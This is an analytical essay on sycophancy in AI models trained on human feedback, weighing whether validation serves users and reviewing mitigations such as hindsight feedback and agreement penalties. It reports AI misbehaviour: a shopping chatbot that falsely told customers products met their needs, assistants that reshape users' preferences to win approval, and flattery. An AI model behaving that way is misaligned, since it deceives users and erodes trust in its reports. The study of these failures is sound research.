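Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. Infante and colleagues doubt that reflection has this authority. They suggest that conscious reasoning may mainly help our automatic responses when those run into difficulty, so we can't assume it has a complete set of preferences of its own.

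The wish for comfort may also survive reflection. Suppose the founder sleeps on it, learns how readily assistants flatter people, and still wants hers to take her side on evenings like that one. She now endorses the wish while calm and informed. Anyone who still objects must argue that she is wrong about her own good or that someone else's interests matter more.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman's view is compatible with the first argument. As Infante and colleagues report, he denies that satisfying preferences constitutes well-being, even when those preferences are "informed, rational, and generally spruced-up". Preferences are usually good evidence of what benefits people, because people usually consider their own benefit when they choose. But they sometimes knowingly act against their own interests. Satisfying the founder's considered wish for flattery could therefore be bad for her. Anyone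 who argues this, however, needs evidence of harm and can no longer claim to be giving her what she really wants.

### Her brother's interests

The founder wronged her brother, and he has no say in the conversation. The ideal Thoma describes doesn't protect the founder's wish if satisfying it hurts him. Harsanyi also held that preferences arising from malice, envy or resentment should not count when judging what is good for society. The founder isn't malicious, but if the assistant persuades her that her brother was partly to blame, he may not get his apology. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation made people less willing to make amends, though they did not look specifically at people who had already admitted fault.

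A reply that only comforts her avoids most of this conflict. If it calms her enough to ring her brother in the morning, he benefits too. The case for a reply that blames him then depends only on how much more she would enjoy it than plain comfort, which may not be much.

Flattery might also affect how people treat others who had no part in the quarrel. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that people who get used to giving orders to a compliant AI may become more demanding towards other people. They call this norm leakage, and suspect that sycophancy makes it worse.

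In one set of experiments, 1,261 people worked with the same GPT-4 model, but some believed it was a person called Alex. Those who were told it was an AI used more demanding language with it and later judged a stranger's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. In another study of 4,171 people, those who had played economic games with uncooperative bots cooperated less with human partners afterwards.

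Most of this evidence concerns short-term effects, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Neither study compared a flattering assistant with a candid one, and a bot that refuses to cooperate is nearly the opposite of a flatterer. The idea that flattery from an AI makes people harsher towards one another remains a hypothesis.

### What a good assistant would do

Developers don't have to aim at preferences of any kind. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things AI could be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values.

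These targets can differ in the founder's case. She tells the assistant to take her side, but may intend only to feel well enough to face her brother. Her past votes may show that she enjoys hearing other people blamed, although she might prefer plain comfort if she thought about it. Her interests depend on what is actually good for her, and doing what is right means considering her brother too. Gabriel argues that because people disagree about value, we need principles that treat them fairly and can gain wide support.

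In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences can't be the basic target of alignment because people construct them from their values and reasons. They also think that feedback training usually collects something other than preferences. A rater who picks the more helpful of two answers is judging how good each is as an answer, and may not be judging what would be good for her overall.

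One proposal is that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles. Under this proposal, a good general-purpose assistant wouldn't assume that it knows what a user wants. When a choice is hard, it would help the user understand the options and leave the decision to them. It would respect the user's values, which can take priority over their immediate request, and let those values change without manipulating the user. It would also respect other people, and might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone out of anger.

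By this standard, the assistant should probably comfort the founder without blaming her brother, since she loves him and plans to make up with him. It doesn't need to correct her, because she has already said that she was wrong. Her preferences still matter, because the assistant has to learn from them what sort of comfort helps her.

The right reply might depend on the role the AI is filling. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (*Science*, July 2026), Cheng and colleagues write that people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant. Expectations about how often the AI should agree, validate or correct differ by role, and users often want one system to fill several roles.

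The founder is asking for something closer to a friend. Cheng and colleagues were replying to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng points out that humans are likely to be sycophantic too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Some good friends would tell the founder that her brother should have checked the address, and she would know not to take this too seriously.

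Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in these norms to negotiate and agree on them. An anti-paternalist might object that this only allows a larger group to overrule the founder. But most of us are sometimes the one who wants comfort after a quarrel and sometimes the other person in it, so we could reasonably agree that assistants may comfort anyone who asks but should not invent faults in people who aren't there to answer.

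### When the assistant changes what she wants

Talking to the assistant every evening may change what the founder wants. Today she would hate to become someone who never apologises. After several months of hearing that other people are to blame, she might see no reason to apologise and be grateful to the assistant for telling her so. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that feedback training relies on a fixed snapshot of preferences, while users keep changing after developers collect it.

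In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose preferences can change at every step, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would want to see them all the time. The first one he sees scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. The total becomes positive with the third, so an AI that maximises his satisfaction over three or more steps will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

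They compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count. The table applies them to the founder.

| What the assistant tries to satisfy | What could happen to the founder |
|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | It turns her against apologising if her later approval outweighs her early dislike. |
| The preferences she ends up with | It has even more reason to change her, because her present objections don't count. |
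| The preferences she starts with | It helps her remain someone who apologises, but it would also keep a stubborn person stubborn. |
| The preferences she would have developed without it | It can't help her become better than she would have been anyway. |
| Her preferences at each moment, provided it doesn't change how they develop | It may be able to do very little for her. |
| Her preferences now, ignoring the future | It doesn't plan slow changes, but it may still use flattery that works at once. |
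| One set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to decide which version of her is right. |
| All the preferences she could come to have, by doing at least as well for each as no assistant would | It may have to do nothing, because her possible selves disagree. |

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the second of these, because raters judge an answer after reading it. By then the answer may already have flattered or persuaded them.

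Asking people in advance doesn't fully solve the problem. In another example from the same paper, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The founder might similarly tell her assistant on a good day never to take her side in a quarrel, then beg it to do so on a bad day. If the assistant refuses, it helps her keep a promise to herself, but it also puts her earlier wish above her present one.

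Some influence is good, since people go to teachers and therapists partly to change. Carroll and colleagues don't find a rule that separates good influence from bad in every case, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help one another in acceptable ways without such a rule.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a related concern about preferences that people form because they have few options. Some of the people Hobbs and colleagues surveyed may have such preferences. Their wish for validation may be real and reasonable even if it comes partly from isolation, and taking the chatbot away could leave them worse off unless they found something better.

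### Are validated people worse off?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) is the broadest test of whether sycophantic advice distorts decisions. They gave each of 1,510 American adults ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how to invest some money or how much tax somebody owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after talking for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. One chatbot behaved much like an ordinary assistant, while the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

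Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that it would widen the gap. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors also fell by 0.12 standard deviations. Both changes probably happened because the chatbot still raised useful points that people had missed. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

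These results are evidence against the fear that ordinary assistants generally polarise people's decisions. They don't show that sycophancy is harmless, because both chatbots were sycophantic and a candid one might have helped more. The more sycophantic chatbot also increased people's certainty more than the ordinary one did and reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

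Participants did not want the extra flattery either, rating the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and less enjoyable (by 0.03). As in Naveed and Fain's experiment, ordinary assistants may already offer about as much validation as people want.

But no task asked participants about a personal matter, such as whether they had treated their brother badly. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects when someone's identity or self-image is at stake. On personal matters, the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues is closer to the founder's case. It found that people who used the affirming assistant were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than those who used the neutral one.

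Another way to look for harm is to compare how much people like a chatbot with how well they are doing. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, analysed 36,027 turns of conversation between 52 people and the companion chatbot Replika over 21 days. Participants' preference for the chatbot did not correlate with their wellbeing. Signs of preference included treating the chatbot as someone close and praising it, but also emotional distress, negative self-talk and repetitive negative thinking.

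A developer therefore can't assume that a chatbot is good for the people who like it. The missing correlation isn't evidence that it harms them either. With 52 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.27 in either direction would be hard to distinguish from chance. Distressed people may also like the chatbot more because they need comfort more. An anti-paternalist could reply that measures of wellbeing reflect researchers' ideas of a good life, while the founder might care more about a peaceful evening.

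Withholding validation can also do harm. In the letter Simanaitis quotes, Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could make AI seem less empathetic and less usable. If the assistant lectures the founder, she may close it and get neither comfort nor encouragement to ring her brother.

None of these studies focused on people who know they were wrong and want support anyway. Researchers could recruit people who admit fault in a recent quarrel and let them choose between comfort, agreement and candour. A week later, they could ask whether these people had apologised and would make the same choice again. They should also ask the other person in the quarrel.

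## What could feedback training aim at instead?

Developers can change what raters know, which question they answer and how much their answers count. Which change will help depends on why the raters chose the flattering comment on the lunch-delivery plan.

| Why raters choose the flattering comment | What could help | Who would still choose it |
|---|---|---|
| They overlooked the missing wages (rater error) | More time, training, better-qualified raters | People who can't check the plan or who want validation |
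| They can't judge the plan's forecast (unverifiability) | Tools for checking answers, or feedback once the outcome is clear | People who want validation |
| They know the plan is flawed and want encouragement anyway (taste for validation) | Only a different target for training | – |

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters choose the flattering comment: 30 because they overlooked the wages, 15 because they couldn't judge the forecast and 15 because they wanted encouragement. If careful reading and good tools corrected the first two groups, the flattering comment's score would fall from 0.41 above the critical comment's to 1.73 below it. The developer could then leave the preference for validation uncorrected, because it would no longer decide the result. But if 55 of the 60 had wanted encouragement, the flattering comment would still win, 55 to 45.

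Training raters can also change the target without anyone noticing. If the guidelines tell raters to ignore how pleasant a comment is, more of them will choose the criticism. Their votes will then reflect what the guidelines' author thinks an assistant should do, and the developer may wrongly conclude that nobody wanted encouragement.

### Is sycophancy a shallow flaw?

If sycophancy is a shallow flaw, developers should be able to remove it with better data and testing, and some evidence suggests they can. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models the same messages inviting inappropriate agreement. With no information about the user, the models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. The test doesn't penalise needless objections, so a model that challenged every claim would get a perfect score. Still, differences this large suggest that a high rate isn't inevitable. Shapira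 and colleagues also consider sycophancy fairly easy to reduce if a developer can reliably detect agreement.

A taste for validation changes how users react when the flaw is removed, though it doesn't make the flaw harder to remove. Someone who overlooked the wages will be glad the assistant now mentions them, but someone who wanted encouragement may complain or switch to a competitor. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspapers, competition didn't reduce slant that readers wanted, and AI companies may face the same problem. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within days of replacing it with a less agreeable model. Developers may therefore have commercial reasons not to reduce sycophancy, even if they know how.

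This pressure may be weaker than it looks. In studies by Naveed and Fain and by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants didn't prefer an especially sycophantic assistant to an ordinary one, so a company could probably remove the worst flattery without losing many users. Users would resist more if the company tried to make the assistant less agreeable than they are used to.

### Does serving a taste show approval-seeking?

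Some sycophancy may be a sign of a deeper problem, which is that feedback training rewards a model for winning approval, separately from the merit of its answers. A model might learn to win approval by any means that works, and a more capable model might find more effective means.

A model that has learned to give people the comfort they want will often behave just like one that has learned to win approval. The two behave differently when the model could win approval in a way the user would reject if she knew about it. The shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate feedback falsely told customers that products met their requirements, which is evidence that it had learned to win approval. An assistant that tells the founder about the missing wages and then encourages her, as she asked, provides no such evidence, even if a sycophancy test penalizes the encouragement.

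A developer could test for the difference directly by training a model only on votes from well-informed people who like encouragement, then checking whether the model hides its own mistakes to get better ratings.

Researchers disagree about whether models become more or less sycophantic as they improve. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models were more sycophantic. But their theory implies that training has little agreement to amplify when the base model is already confident of the right answer, at least under mild pressure. Quan Cheng predicts that more capable models will be less sycophantic in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper without new experiments.

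More factual knowledge may stop a model from agreeing with false claims, but it doesn't determine how much comfort the model should give the founder. A more capable assistant will probably be better at detecting who wants validation. This could help people who knowingly want it, or make it easier to exploit people who mistake validation for good advice. If models gave more validation as they improved, we would still have to find out which of these was happening.

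### Asking raters a different question

A developer could ask raters which comment is better advice and, separately, which they would rather receive. Take the validation-seeking raters from the earlier example, who thought the flattering comment was worse advice by 0.6 (d = −0.6) but added 1.01 for validation (b = 1.01). Their answer about advice gives d, and their answer about what they would rather receive gives d + b, so the developer can work out b and decide how much of it to count:

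flattering comment's lead = d + k·b

If k is 0, the developer counts only the quality of the advice, and the flattering comment scores 0.6 lower than the other comment. If k is 1, the developer also counts the whole taste for validation, and the flattering comment scores 0.41 higher. The two comments tie when k is about 0.59.

Because training enlarges small leads, a modest change in k can greatly change how often the assistant flatters. With an evenly balanced base model and β at 10, the assistant would flatter the founder 28% of the time if k were 0.5 and 74% if k were 0.7. Raters' answers to either question can't settle what k should be, so somebody still has to decide how much a wish for validation should count.

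Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that a measured preference depends on who the raters are, which examples they see and what the developer asks them to judge. They suggest that more representative groups of raters might show more opposition to inappropriate validation. The three datasets they studied differ in all these respects, so we can't tell how much changing the question alone would affect the measured preference. A developer could test this cheaply by showing raters the same answers and randomly assigning which question each rater gets.

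### Feedback after the consequences

Raters often judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so their ratings depend on how they expect things to turn out. An assistant can raise those ratings by making raters too optimistic. Liang and colleagues propose that raters judge advice in hindsight, after seeing its consequences. They simulate those consequences so that nobody is harmed by bad advice.

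In this method, a simulated customer talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirements, and a simulated judge compares the chatbot's service in light of that outcome. The outcome simulation can leave out what the chatbot said about the product, so exaggerating the product's merits may still persuade the customer to buy it but no longer makes the outcome look better.

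The researchers scored each purchase by how well it served the customer. The cheapest suitable product scored 1, a more expensive suitable one scored less, buying nothing scored 0 and an unsuitable product scored −1. When they trained a chatbot on immediate feedback, simulated customers grew more satisfied while their purchases got worse. In the study with 200 human participants, the average score was −0.16 with a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 with one trained on hindsight feedback.

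Participants' ratings before they learned the outcome differed by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. In this setting, a developer could make the chatbot much more useful with almost no loss of immediate approval. The loss may be larger for personal advice, where an honest answer can hurt more than learning that a television lacks 8K resolution.

Hindsight training on shopping also seemed to reduce sycophancy slightly in general. On a general sycophancy test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight 0.667. These differences are too small to suggest that hindsight training on shopping would fix sycophancy in general.

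Rating with hindsight corrects raters' false expectations but still lets them prefer validation. If the raters of the lunch-delivery plan saw a simulated year of losses, those who had overlooked the wages would probably switch to the critical comment, while those who still thought the encouragement was worth having would keep their votes. A developer who wants to serve reflective preferences might welcome this, since the remaining votes for encouragement would come from people who had seen the losses it could lead to.

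However, the advice may have changed what the rater values, so Carroll and colleagues' objection to serving the preferences a person ends up with also applies to ratings given in hindsight.

A simulation can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot gains nothing by distorting a prediction that doesn't depend on what it says. But it will still learn from the prediction's mistakes. If the simulator expects nearly every new business to succeed, encouraging someone to start one will look like good advice in hindsight. The researchers acknowledge that their method may need to be more adaptive when consequences unfold over many steps, as in a business or a family.

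### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

A developer can also leave the votes alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from any answer that agrees with a user's false claim:

corrected score = r − λ·A

Here r is the original score, and A is 1 if the answer agrees with the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement is

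λ = max{0, (1/β)·ln(m₁/m₀)}

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β·r) among agreeing and correcting answers. If every flattering comment on the plan scores 0.41 more than every critical one, the penalty is 0.41, which cancels the lead. Otherwise the penalty depends on how hard the developer trains. In the earlier example, every flattering comment scored 1, nine-tenths of the critical comments scored 0 and the rest scored 3. The penalty there would be about 0.40 under mild pressure (β = 0.5). Under stronger pressure (β = 2) it would be zero, because the high-scoring criticism already outweighs the flattery.

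The correction takes the same amount of reward from any two comments that agree with the false claim, so the assistant still learns which is clearer or kinder. Among assistants that agree no more often than the base model did, the corrected one is closest to the one uncorrected training would have produced.

But the minimum penalty would not correct a base model that already agrees too often. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in the models they tested was there before preference training. A developer could choose a larger penalty. If the base model flatters the founder half the time and β is 10, raising the penalty from 0.41 to 0.63 would cut flattery to about 10%.

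Calculating a separate penalty for every request would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all false claims. They did not train a model with either version, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The developer needs to know which claims are false and to detect agreement reliably, even when an assistant only hints at it or leaves out an objection. If the detector misses some forms of agreement, training may teach the assistant to use them.

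When the user's claim is false, the penalty overrides the ratings of both mistaken raters and those who want validation. When the founder has the facts right and wants to hear that she was brave to start a business, there is no false claim to penalise. A developer who uses the penalty has decided that people's preference for validation shouldn't count when it requires endorsing a falsehood.

### Writing down how an assistant should behave

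Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to consider feedback based on explicit rules or AI judges, which need not copy raters' biases. Several AI companies have published such rules.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says they should not flatter users or always agree with them, and should avoid fostering isolation or emotional reliance. In August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the October reorganisation of the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

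Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains some of these values. To support human agency, a model should leave people better able to understand their situation, make their own decisions and act on them. Care involves considering everyone a decision affects, which in the founder's quarrel would include her brother. Honesty means not telling her that her brother should have checked the address unless the assistant has reason to think so. But the values don't determine how much the assistant should comfort her before it mentions an apology.

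Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. By this standard, Claude could encourage the founder every evening if she would approve of that when calm. When aims conflict, the constitution generally puts ethics, including honesty, ahead of helpfulness.

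These norms let developers reject a wish for flattery without pretending that raters made a mistake. They also give outsiders something specific to criticise. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version much like the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The founder's quarrel is a hard case because what she wants is partly harmless and partly unfair to someone else.

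Publishing a norm doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026), drawing on a Reuters story, reports that after the October revision OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring new training methods.

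Training a model to follow a norm can also bring sycophancy back. In the AI-judge experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, rules that emphasised values such as supportiveness led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that emphasised the opposite, and about 2 points more than neutral rules.

The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It was 3.97 points for social harmony, where the rules rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary rules cause the problem. It does show that a norm of being supportive can be turned into a rule that rewards agreement. A developer can at least find and change a written rule like this, which is harder to do with a reward model fitted to thousands of votes.

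### Training on what is wrong

Quan Cheng argues that developers should ask people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. Judging which answer is better means weighing accuracy, tone, length and much else, and the right balance depends on the situation. Factual errors, contradictions and dangerous instructions are easier to identify separately. Each new prohibition rules out more bad answers and readmits none, so a long enough list should leave mostly acceptable answers.

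The paper cites work in which penalising wrong mathematical solutions, without rewarding right ones, improved a model about as much as standard reinforcement learning. Mathematics suits this method because a program can check the answer. A rule against overlooking wages would be almost as easy to apply to the founder's plan, but a rule against excessive praise would be harder because someone has to decide how much praise the plan deserves.

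A taste for validation can also influence what people complain about. If asked what is wrong with the critical comment, the founder might say it is discouraging. Naveed and Fain's participants found the objective assistant less respectful than the others, although it had been instructed to be respectful. If a developer turned such complaints into prohibitions, the assistant could learn to avoid criticism. A rule against discouraging people could also conflict with a rule against dishonesty, since any honest comment on a very bad plan might be discouraging.

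Quan Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone may be hard to define by prohibitions, and proposes keeping preference training for them. Raters could then influence how gently the assistant mentions the wages but not whether it mentions them. The paper also credits such rules with making Claude less sycophantic than other models, but reports no measurements of its own. Claude models were among those with very low rates in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, but companies' training differs in too many ways to attribute this result to the rules.

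### Letting users decide

A developer could also let users decide, within limits, how much validation they get. OpenAI's Spec already divides authority in a similar way. The company sets the outer limits, businesses that build on its models direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by the company and the business. The founder could then ask for gentle or blunt comments, but she couldn't make the assistant tell her that a losing business was profitable.

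This would suit people with different tastes better than training one assistant on everybody's votes. ChatGPT's personality settings already offer some choice of tone. But many users will never open the settings, so the developer still has to choose a default. Users who do choose a setting may regret it when they need a different sort of advice.

A model could infer the setting from a user's history instead of asking her, but this could give her validation she never chose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a user's profile increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, but by only 3.9 if a long technical conversation came between the profile and the question. Long conversations full of personal details also increased inappropriate agreement, by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the details belonged to somebody else. The models were evidently responding to more than what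 this particular user wanted.

The researchers suggest that developers summarise profiles differently or withhold them when a question calls for correction. Under OpenAI's new Spec, by contrast, models should use conversations and memories to understand people's intentions and preferences. A developer could try to do both by letting memory affect the assistant's tone but not its verdict. The founder would still hear about the wages, but in the gentle wording she likes.

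### Warmth without endorsement

All this depends on whether an assistant can be warm without endorsing what the user says. People who chose the affirming assistant often said it understood them best, and some of them may want understanding more than agreement. A person can write a reply that shows understanding without agreeing, but it is less clear that developers can train a model to do so reliably.

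In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations more warmly while keeping their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten answers and tested them on medical questions, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The models made mistakes 7.43 percentage points more often on average than before the training. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

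General loss of ability doesn't explain this well. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on a test of general knowledge. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also didn't learn to flatter from people's votes, since nobody voted on the rewritten answers. Just telling a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

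The study doesn't show that understanding someone's feelings must make an assistant less accurate. The rewritten answers were meant to include validating language as well as empathy and informality, so the models may have learned to validate people along with the friendlier style. The models also date from 2024, and companies may use more sophisticated training than the researchers did.

The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. They leave open whether either approach would preserve both qualities. The study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues offers a small hint that both can be preserved. Mentorship was the only one of the 20 values whose emphasis didn't raise inappropriate agreement above the neutral average. Mentors are expected to correct people as well as support them, so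 the rules for mentorship may not have equated support with agreement, but one exception in 20 could easily be chance.

Raters could help teach the difference between warmth and misleading reassurance if developers chose the comparisons carefully. One pair might contain a warm and a cold comment that both point out the wages missing from a founder's plan, so that choosing the warm one rewards only its tone. Another might contain two equally warm comments, one of which says the plan is ready to launch. Well-informed raters who prefer the warm comment in the first pair and the accurate one in the second would teach the assistant to be kind without misleading the founder. Raters who choose the misleading comment want more than warmth, and a developer can't satisfy them without giving up some accuracy.
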